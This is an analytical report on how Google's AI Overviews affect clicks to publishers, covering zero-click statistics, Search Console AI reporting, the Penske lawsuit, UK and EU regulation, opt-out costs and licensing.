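Search Engine Land's *Google zero-click searches hit 68% in early 2026* (2026) explains that SparkToro counted clicks on organic results, ads and Google's own services, such as Maps and YouTube, but not further searches. If someone searches for "best tents", sees nothing useful, then searches for "best tents for two" and clicks a review, SparkToro counts the first search as zero-click. Datos puts it in a separate category, which made up 15% to 16% of US searches in early 2026. Adding that category to the 22.4% gives a zero-click rate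 of about 38%. *Explaining zero-click search* (Rijo, 2026) also uses the wider definition, counting a search as zero-click if the person "searches again".

Phones could account for much of the gap of about 30 points. But if 38% of desktop searches end without a click, 83% of mobile searches would have to do the same to bring the overall rate to 68%. That seems high, so the two panels and their rules probably differ in other ways.

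SparkToro treated a mobile search as over after ten seconds of inactivity, because what people did later looked like the start of something new. In the Melbourne eye-tracking study, people spent 27 seconds per page looking at the AI Overview. If reading counts as inactivity, someone who reads an AI Overview on a phone for that long and then taps a source would be counted as making a zero-click search. The rule would then miss some of the clicks that more prominent icons should bring. On the other hand, SparkToro's study left out Google's search app, where Fishkin thinks zero-click searches are even more common.

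Both trends can be real, since Datos compared March with December, while SparkToro compared 2026 with 2024 and used a different panel for each year. AI Mode hardly affects either figure. It received only 0.34% of searches in SparkToro's data, so even a very successful pop-up there would not have changed the national rate.

### What Search Console counts

Site owners got their first separate figures for AI answers on 3 June 2026. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced reports on impressions, which site owners could break down by page, country, device and date. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Google added clicks on 1 December, two days before its deadline for giving UK publishers click data.

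*New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the definitions, which apply Search Console's usual meanings of click and impression to links in AI features. Google's older rules cover some of the details. Google counts one click if a user clicks a link, comes back and clicks it again. A follow-up question in AI Mode is a new query, so a site cited in both answers can get two impressions. Two links to the same site in one AI feature count as one impression in the report's chart, according to Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*. Links that open another Google search don't count as clicks or impressions for any site.

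Accounts have differed on whether Google counts impressions for links that users can't see at first. In *Search Console's New AI Data Is a Start*, published by Practical Ecommerce, Ann Smarty took John Mueller of Google to mean that a link behind a "Show all" button earns an impression even if the user never presses the button. But Search Engine Roundtable reports that Mueller replied to Smarty on 1 July that Google counts a link when it is shown, for example after someone clicks to expand the answer.

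That should apply to links in a pop-up once the card opens. But Mueller was not talking about hovering, and Search Engine Journal's *Google's Mueller Explains How AI Search Impressions Get Counted* noted in June that the help page didn't cover links that users must activate. So it is unclear whether every site on a card gets an impression if the card opens for only half a second as the cursor passes over an icon.

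Pop-ups could also distort click-through rates by position. Google gives every link in an AI Overview the same position, so when the Overview is at the top of the page, all its links are in position 1. *Google Position 1 CTR fell 44% in 2026* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that the click-through rate for the top result fell by 88% on desktop during the year but only 3% on mobile. The second position now has a higher desktop rate than the first. People's habits are unlikely to have changed so much on desktop and so little on mobile. If the figures come from Search Console, pop-ups may have contributed to the desktop drop by adding position 1 impressions that seldom lead to clicks. This is only a guess, and the side panel was already showing many of the same links on desktop.

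The new reports don't separate clicks by type of link, which is their main gap for judging the pop-ups. They count a click in a pop-up the same way as one in the side panel or on a link in the text, and the Search report combines AI Overviews with AI Mode. Wilson-Beales points out that the Search report may also include clicks on news headlines in a "Top Stories" box inside an AI Overview, since Google's help pages don't cover this. Those headlines could account for some of the healthy click-through rates.

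Site owners also can't see individual searches. Google says it can't show them for privacy reasons, because so many are unique, and will group them by topic instead. At launch, Google had not yet released those groups or a figure for each site's share of AI impressions, according to Southern (2026), in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*. Outside software can't collect the AI figures automatically, so anyone combining data from many sites has to export them by hand.

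### Google's 50% and the first analyses

When Google released the click data, it said that among sites that get impressions in its AI features every day, "50% see a higher click-through rate from those features than from Search overall." The other half see the same rate or a lower one. Within two days, Schwartz, Wilson-Beales and Search Engine Journal had published figures that seemed less favourable.

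Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, looked at about ten sites with 165 million AI impressions and roughly 250,000 clicks between them, an average click-through rate of 0.15%. The individual sites ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%. One site had 92.8% of the impressions and 68.5% of the clicks, which is enough to work out how the rest did without it:

| | AI impressions | Clicks | CTR |
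|---|---|---|---|
| Largest site | 153.1m | 171,000 | 0.11% |
| All the others | 11.9m | 79,000 | 0.66% |
| Total | 165m | 250,000 | 0.15% |

The average therefore mostly reflects the largest site. The other nine sites together had a rate six times as high, and half of the ten had a rate of 1% or more. The 0.15% average measures how often people click on these sites' links in AI answers overall, but the rates in the middle of the list are more useful to a typical site owner.

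Google's 50% figure counts every site once, whatever its size, so a large site with a very low click-through rate counts no more than a small blog with a good one. Google's claim about half of all sites could be true even if most AI impressions were on sites that do worse in AI answers.

Data from Schwartz's own site, Search Engine Roundtable, fit Google's claim. Its click-through rate was 0.7% in AI answers, against 0.4% in Search overall. He found the same pattern on many similar sites, but other sites showed the reverse. He also asked site owners on X and LinkedIn which of their rates was higher. Slightly more chose Search overall than AI answers, though the respondents were self-selected.

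At most of the publisher sites Wilson-Beales checked, the AI click-through rate was lower than the overall rate. He cautions that his sites aren't a fair sample of the web and that he isn't calling Google wrong. AI answers brought a "noticeable minority" of web clicks to the typical site. Between the two periods he compared, AI impressions rose on every site while the click-through rate fell on most of them. Clicks could have risen or fallen as a result, depending on the size of each change. For example, a site whose impressions doubled while its rate fell by a third would get a third more clicks.

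Search Engine Journal's *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (2026) combined data from ten sites and found that AI answers had less than half the click-through rate of web results. Six days later, Southern's *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages* (2026) reported that AI answers had the lower rate across whole sites, but when he compared the same pages, they had the higher rate for every type of page except homepages.

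This sounds impossible, but homepages can cause it. People who search for a site by name usually click its homepage in the ordinary results, which raises the site's overall rate. AI answers mostly cite articles. Here is an invented site with one homepage and many articles:

| | Ordinary results | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Homepage | 300 clicks from 1,000 impressions (30%) | 5 clicks from 100 impressions (5%) |
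| Articles | 90 clicks from 9,000 impressions (1%) | 18 clicks from 900 impressions (2%) |
| Whole site | 390 clicks from 10,000 impressions (3.9%) | 23 clicks from 1,000 impressions (2.3%) |

The articles do twice as well in AI answers, but the site as a whole does worse there. The middle row is the relevant one for an editor deciding whether AI answers give articles a fair chance. Compared with the overall rate, the AI rate will tend to be low for sites that many people search for by name, such as large newspapers, and high for small specialist sites that few people look up that way. This may partly explain why Schwartz's site and Wilson-Beales's publishers had opposite results.

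The way impressions are counted skews Google's comparison, regardless of the size of the sites. An ordinary result gets an impression when the results page loads, even if the user never scrolls down to it, but a link in an AI Overview gets one only when it comes into view. Unseen results therefore lower the click-through rate in Search overall much more than the rate in AI answers. Google's claim could be true even if people who see both kinds of link are less likely to click the one in the AI answer.

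Google compared AI answers with "Search overall", which also includes the AI figures. If AI answers have a higher rate than the rest of a site's results, they will generally still have a higher rate than the total, but by a smaller margin.

None of these figures comes with a matching figure from before 17 February, so the 0.7% click-through rate in AI answers might be higher or lower than it was under the old design.

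### The site that opted out for 28 days

Before Google released its click data, one site owner found a way to estimate the clicks from AI answers. In August 2026 Google began letting sites opt out of AI answers worldwide while staying in the ordinary results. *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (Shepard, 2026) describes how Shepard did this with the site of his SEO company, Zyppy. Google stopped citing the site within an hour. After 28 days he opted back in and compared the total clicks in Search Console with and without the AI links.

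He estimated that AI answers supplied about 21% of the site's clicks from Google but only about 10% of its impressions. He put the AI click-through rate at about 0.9%, plausibly between 0.7% and 1.1%, compared with about 0.4% for the site overall. Schwartz later found similar rates for Search Engine Roundtable, another site about SEO.

Shepard also found that the site's ordinary results had a click-through rate about 2.3% higher when AI answers cited the site too. He suggests that people trust a name more when they see it twice. Including this effect, he attributes 23% of the site's clicks to AI answers. Search Console gave him only the total, so he used statistical analysis to estimate how many were clicks on AI links and how many were extra clicks on ordinary results.

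The percentages come from small numbers. The site had between 500 and 1,000 AI impressions a day, which at 0.9% means about five to nine clicks. By the same calculation, its total from Google was about 20 to 40 clicks a day. One popular page moving up or down a few places in the ordinary results during those 28 days could have changed the total by as much as the AI links did. Shepard warns readers not to apply his result to other sites, and says he had worked hard to get his own site cited.

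His test still shows what a cited site stands to lose by opting out. After the site left, the AI Overviews continued to appear, with links to other sites. The 21% is therefore the value of being cited when an AI answer appears anyway. It isn't comparable to the 40% of clicks that AI Overviews removed in the randomised experiment, which compared pages with and without an AI Overview. The test also doesn't show how much of the 21% came from the pop-ups, which were available both before and after the site opted out.

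### How to isolate the pop-up

A comparison of clicks before and after 17 February would be hard to interpret even with perfect click data. Google made its link icons more prominent on the same day, so any increase could come from the icons rather than the pop-ups. Over a longer period, other changes could also have affected clicks. Google changed its AI links again in May and October, moved many of them further down the answer in the autumn, and changed its ads and the range of searches that get an AI Overview.

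The pop-ups don't work on mobile, so comparing desktop with mobile could separate their effect from that of the icons, but only if clicks on both would otherwise have changed in the same way. Goodwin reports that in 2026 the top result's click-through rate fell far more on desktop than on mobile, so a modest effect of the pop-ups could easily go undetected.

A randomised experiment would avoid these problems. Google could randomly assign desktop users to four groups, with either the old or the new icons, and with or without pop-ups. Everything else would stay the same, including the text of the answers and the pages they cite. Any difference in clicks between people with and without pop-ups would then be the effect of the pop-ups. Google could also compare the four groups to see whether pop-ups work better with icons that people notice.

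Google should assign people, rather than individual searches, to groups, because someone who discovers the cards in one search may look for them in the next. The test should last at least several weeks, because people may open the cards at first just because they are new.

The most important measure would be visits to outside websites per search, counting clicks from anywhere on the page, because some clicks in the cards would only replace clicks on ordinary results. Google should also record how many people opened a card without clicking a link, how many came straight back from the website, and which sites gained or lost visits.

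Outsiders could run a smaller version with a browser extension. Agarwal and Sen's extension hid whole AI Overviews, and a similar one could stop the cards from opening for half of its users. But by the usual formula, each group would need about 55,000 searches with an AI Overview to have a good chance of detecting a 10% rise in clicks on citation links, from 28 to about 31 per 1,000 such searches. That is about four times as many as each group made in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, and the true requirement is higher because one person's searches tend to resemble each other. An experiment the size of theirs could easily detect a doubling in clicks.

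Measuring the effect on visits from the whole page is much harder. By the same formula, detecting three extra clicks per 1,000 searches on top of about 370 would take more than 400,000 searches in each group. Google can easily collect that many, and may already have done so in the testing Stein mentioned when he announced the pop-ups.

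## What publishers wanted besides more visible links

Suppose a local newspaper reports that a dam may overflow, and Google uses the report in an AI Overview. The editor might want readers to see the paper's name and a link to the report (visibility). She might want to know how many people saw the link and clicked it (data). She might want to keep the report out of AI answers but still in Google's ordinary results (control). Or she might want Google to pay for using the report, whether or not anyone clicks (payment).

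The February redesign only made publishers' links more visible. Google announced the pop-ups without click figures, a way for publishers to opt out, or any payment. Publishers' lawsuits and complaints to regulators were mainly about control and payment, which better links can't provide.

### Penske's lawsuit

The most detailed criticism in a publisher's own words is Penske Media Corporation's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Amended Complaint* (2026). Penske, which owns Rolling Stone, Billboard, Variety and more than 20 other publications, filed it in a US federal court on 12 February, five days before Google announced the pop-ups.

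Penske described an old bargain in which publishers let Google copy their pages into its search index for free, and Google sent them visitors who brought in money from advertising and subscriptions. Penske wrote that Google had "shattered" this bargain by making publishers accept the use of their articles in AI products as a condition of appearing in search. Almost all of Penske's visits from search engines come through Google, so it could not realistically leave. It quoted the chief executive of another publisher, People Inc., who said that "if we block them, we then block search also".

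Penske said Google used its articles in AI answers without paying, although companies without a search monopoly had paid publishers "tens of millions" for licences. It said the answers then took away its visitors. Even if the pop-ups brought back every lost visitor, Penske would still have no licence fee and no say in how Google used its articles.

Google had asked the judge in January to dismiss the case for lack of a legal basis, according to PYMNTS's *Google Asks Judge to Reject Media Company Claims Over AI Search Overviews* (2026). As Penske Media Corporation recounts the arguments, Google said it had never promised publishers any traffic and "cannot force users to click on links". Penske replied that Google's side of the bargain was to show links in a way that led people to click, a standard that prominent links would not meet if nobody clicked them.

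Judge Amit Mehta dismissed the case on 30 September 2026, together with a similar one from the education company Chegg. "An expectation is not an agreement," he wrote. *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed* (Schwartz, 2026) explains that the publishers had not pointed to any negotiated terms, commitments or messages showing that both sides had agreed to a deal. Press Gazette reported that in March, Mehta had dismissed a suit by two small newspaper publishers, partly because he did not consider Google Search and AI Overviews separate products.

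The ruling doesn't settle whether AI Overviews reduced visits to Penske's sites. At this stage of a case, a US judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would break the law. Mehta wrote that the court was not "unsympathetic" to publishers and suggested that Congress or regulators might be better placed to deal with the problem (Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*). Jason Kint, who runs the trade body Digital Content Next, complained that publishers had already raised the same harm, without success, in the US government's monopoly case against Google. Neither Penske nor Chegg is known to have appealed.

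If Google never agreed to send publishers traffic, US publishers also have no contract that entitles them to good links. Google can make its links more prominent in February and less so in November, as Peec AI's figures on inline links suggest it did.

### Lost traffic at large and small publishers

DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail and Metro, told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that its click-through rates had fallen by up to 89%. According to Search Engine Journal, that figure was for certain queries with AI Overviews. It is a worst case from a company that wanted the regulator to act, and it is much larger than the average fall in Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

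Chartbeat, a company that measures online audiences, found that visits from Google Search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI Overviews killed 58 per cent of publisher clicks* (2026). Chartbeat data that Axios published in March 2026 show how losses over two years varied with a publisher's size. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the percentages.

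| Publisher size | Change in visits from search | Visits left of every 1,000 | Increase needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −60% | 400 | 150% |
| Medium | −47% | 530 | 89% |
| Large | −22% | 780 | 28% |

These are before-and-after comparisons, so they also include losses from ads, changes in Google's rankings and readers switching to chatbots. They don't show why small publishers lost more. One possibility is that people often search for large publishers by name, and AI Overviews seldom appear for those searches.

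The pop-ups might even widen the gap between small and big publishers if people who see the names on a card choose the best-known one. A small publisher needs a much larger increase than a big one to recover, but may be less likely to get it.

Google disputes that the web is in trouble. Nick Fox told the BBC that "the web is thriving", and Liz Reid has said that total clicks are "relatively stable" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). Google and Chartbeat could both be right, because Reid was talking about clicks to all websites and Chartbeat's figures cover publishers. If clicks moved from newspapers to Reddit and YouTube, Google's total would stay the same.

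Some other widely quoted figures are weaker evidence. Abu-Fadel also cites a drop in Google Search's share of the New York Times's traffic, which according to Similarweb fell from 44% to 35.5% in three years, but that share would also fall if more readers went straight to the Times's website.

### What regulators asked of Google

The CMA went furthest. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, a legal designation that lets the CMA set rules for the company. It imposed a rule about publishers on 3 June 2026. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI and to explain clearly how it uses that content.

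The British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction* explains that Google must also credit publishers in AI answers with a link that is easy to spot and give them data on how people engage with their material. After a consultation, the CMA added a right to refuse the use of content for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing AI model. According to SCL's *CMA imposes new conduct requirement on Google Search under the DMCC Act*, the CMA did this to assure publishers that they control every AI use of their work.

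These rules cover visibility, data and control, and they make clear links in AI answers a legal duty in the UK. The CMA left payment to negotiation. It said the new tools would put publishers "in a stronger position to negotiate content deals with Google", according to Nation.Cymru's *Google must allow publishers to opt out of AI search results*. Google has nine months to make the changes, until about March 2027, though the deadline for click data came earlier, on 3 December.

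Google was already exploring ways to let sites opt out, according to its *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, which called the subject complex. It later told the CMA that it expected to launch parts of the new control in June. The CMA concluded from Google's progress that complying was unlikely to be very burdensome, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today*.

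As far as is known, the European Commission has not finished the investigation it opened in December 2025, which covers both payment and control. The European Publishers Council, a trade body, had complained to the Commission that publishers must either accept unlicensed use of their work or risk losing search traffic.

Google could cite its opt-out in response to publishers' demands for control, so the Commission asked publishers whether it was good enough. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they had until 28 August to reply. At the end of October, five French publishers' groups sent the Commission evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France on 22 July. Fines in the case can reach 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo,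 2026).

An opt-out would not address compensation. In August a French press association asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for using articles in AI Overviews. In *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*, Stanciuc (2026) compares the request to a French ruling against Meta in July.

### More links in May

Google's next announcements were about visibility again. The table shows what each of its main changes in 2026 gave publishers.

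| Date | Change | What it gave publishers |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | Hover pop-ups and clearer link icons | Visibility |
| 6 May | Five changes to links | Visibility |
| Late May | Article carousels and source labels | Visibility |
| 3 June | Test of an opt-out, and impression reports | Control and some data |
| 31 August | Worldwide rollout of both | Control and some data |
| October | More links, some of them higher up | Visibility |
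| 1 December | Click figures | Data |

Budaraju (2026) announced the changes of 6 May in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*. Many AI answers now end with suggestions for further reading. Someone who asks how cities have added green space might see a case study of a restored stream in Seoul. Google also began putting more links beside the relevant text. For example, a cyclist planning a ride down the California coast may find a touring guide next to the bullet point about terrain.

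The other changes were hover previews for single links, labels on links to news sites a user subscribes to, and quotes from forums and social media with the names of their authors or communities.

Some of these could help publishers more than the February pop-ups. A list of further reading reaches people just as they finish the answer, and it can include pages the answer doesn't cite. The effect of the quotes is less certain. Search Engine Journal notes that someone who reads a useful forum quote in the AI answer may see no need to visit the forum. To get the subscriber labels, publishers have to link their subscription systems with Google, which makes them more dependent on the company.

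Later in May, Google announced carousels of articles for some questions about developing news. Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* explained that people asking these questions often want to read an article, but that a little context first helps them choose one. At least for news, Google was presenting the AI answer as a short introduction to the articles, which differs from the view of it that worried Penske.

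Google also extended "Highly Cited" labels to more article links on its results pages. The label marks articles that many other stories refer to. If a local reporter reveals a school board scandal and national papers repeat the story, the label could help readers find the original. Otherwise, a better-known paper might get those visits by rewriting it.

Google also began labeling Preferred Sources, sites that users have chosen in their settings, in AI answers. Google said people were twice as likely to click on a Preferred Source. But people choose sites they already like, so they would probably click on those sites more often even without a label.

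### The wait for click data

The changes in May gave publishers no way to see how many clicks they were getting from AI answers. This was Search Engine Journal's main criticism of the 6 May announcement. A newspaper could set up subscriber labels but couldn't see whether they brought in more readers. A year earlier, Google executives had described clicks from AI search as "more highly qualified", but when asked for evidence, a representative said the company had "no data to share".

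Google has the means to measure such things. A spokesperson said in April 2026 that the company runs tens of thousands of experiments on live search traffic every year, according to CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026).

The reports that Google began testing in June counted only impressions, not clicks. Google began testing the opt-out on the same day, and Southern (2026), in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out, But Not The Data*, objected that site owners needed click figures to decide whether to use it. A site with 50,000 impressions a month in AI answers would get 45 visits at a click-through rate of 0.09%, but 2,370 at 4.74%. The December figures showed that real sites can differ this much. An owner who knew only the impressions could not tell whether the site would lose almost no traffic by opting out or a large part of it.

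Southern (2026) reported in *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* that Google still had nothing to announce on 2 November. Google released the click data on 1 December, nearly seven months after the first May announcement and two days before the UK deadline. It made the data available to site owners generally, not just in the UK. The timing suggests that the CMA's deadline mattered, though Google had said in June that it would add more metrics.

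The new figures only partly address the criticism. Wilson-Beales notes that they can't be used to measure how many visits AI answers have displaced. They do let site owners estimate what they would lose by leaving, but impressions may greatly overstate that loss in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles, where Wilson-Beales found an especially wide gap between impressions and clicks.

### What opting out costs

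Site owners can opt out with a switch in Search Console. Google then stops drawing on the site for its AI answers and stops linking to it there. The opt-out covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI Overviews in Discover, and Southern reported in July that Google expected to add more features. Google states that sites that opt out get no impressions or traffic from these features. In Shepard's test on Zyppy's site, links in these features had supplied roughly a fifth of all clicks from Google.

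Google also says it doesn't use the choice as a ranking signal in its other search results. A page that was third in the ordinary results should therefore stay third. But it will still be below any AI Overview, because withdrawing a site from the answer doesn't remove the answer from the results page. People can still read a summary based on other sites and leave without clicking anything.

Search Engine Land's *Google just released an AI opt-out feature* warns site owners that "someone else will take its place" if their content disappears from AI answers. This discourages sites from opting out first. If one knitting site opts out, Google can use a dozen others to explain how to fix a dropped stitch, and the site loses its links without gaining anything. If all of them opted out, Google might have too little material to write an answer, and people would have to visit a site. But each site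 would then be tempted to opt back in and be the only one cited. Google might also use forum posts or videos instead.

In a survey that The Next Web mentions, a third of publishers said they would block AI Overviews once they had the tools.

News publishers that opt out of AI Overviews could also lose visits from Top Stories, Google's carousel of recent articles, which is an important source of traffic for many newspapers. *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (Southern, 2026) reports that Newzdash found some of these carousels now appear inside AI Overviews. If Google treats such a carousel as part of the AI Overview, a newspaper that opts out would disappear from it too. As of late July, Google had not said whether this would happen. The risk is plausible, but nobody has published figures on how many visits a newspaper would lose.

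More prominent links make it harder for publishers to withdraw from AI answers. If the pop-ups, carousels and further reading work as Google says they do, a site that withdraws will lose more visits than it would if its links were hard to see, and AI Overviews will keep taking clicks from its ordinary search results. Publishers who want to withdraw therefore have a reason to be wary of better links, even if those links bring them readers.

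The first version of the switch also applies to a whole site, so a newspaper can't let Google summarise its cinema listings but not its investigations. Google told the CMA that it could offer control over individual pages but would need the full nine months, according to PPC Land. *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google was releasing the site-wide switch to everyone on 31 August.

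Some editors want control over their headlines in search results as well as over AI answers. In March 2026 The Verge reported that Google was using AI to rewrite headlines in search results. One headline about Microsoft became "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". Shelby Blackley, who manages newsroom SEO at The Athletic, told CJR that "it feels almost like all control is being taken away". Google said this was a small experiment to match titles to searches and that it had no plans to roll it out. The AI opt-out doesn't cover how Google writes headlines in its ordinary results.

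### Payment and licensing

Google does pay some publishers. About 400, including The Washington Post, CNN, Axios and the Financial Times, take part in its News AI licensing pilot, Abu-Fadel reports. The Information and Digiday have reported that Google is also testing payments for content used in AI Overviews and AI Mode. The reported test is separate from the pilot, so a publisher in the pilot is not necessarily paid when AI answers use its articles. The test's terms are not public.

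After the Penske ruling, The Information concluded that US publishers had few options left apart from licensing deals, according to Rao. The CMA expects the opt-out to help publishers negotiate such deals, since they can now threaten to withdraw their work without leaving Search. The threat is stronger if Google can't easily replace their work. The Financial Times, for example, has reporting that Google can't get elsewhere. But a small site with a page on removing wine stains competes with hundreds of others, so it probably can't persuade Google to pay by threatening to opt out.
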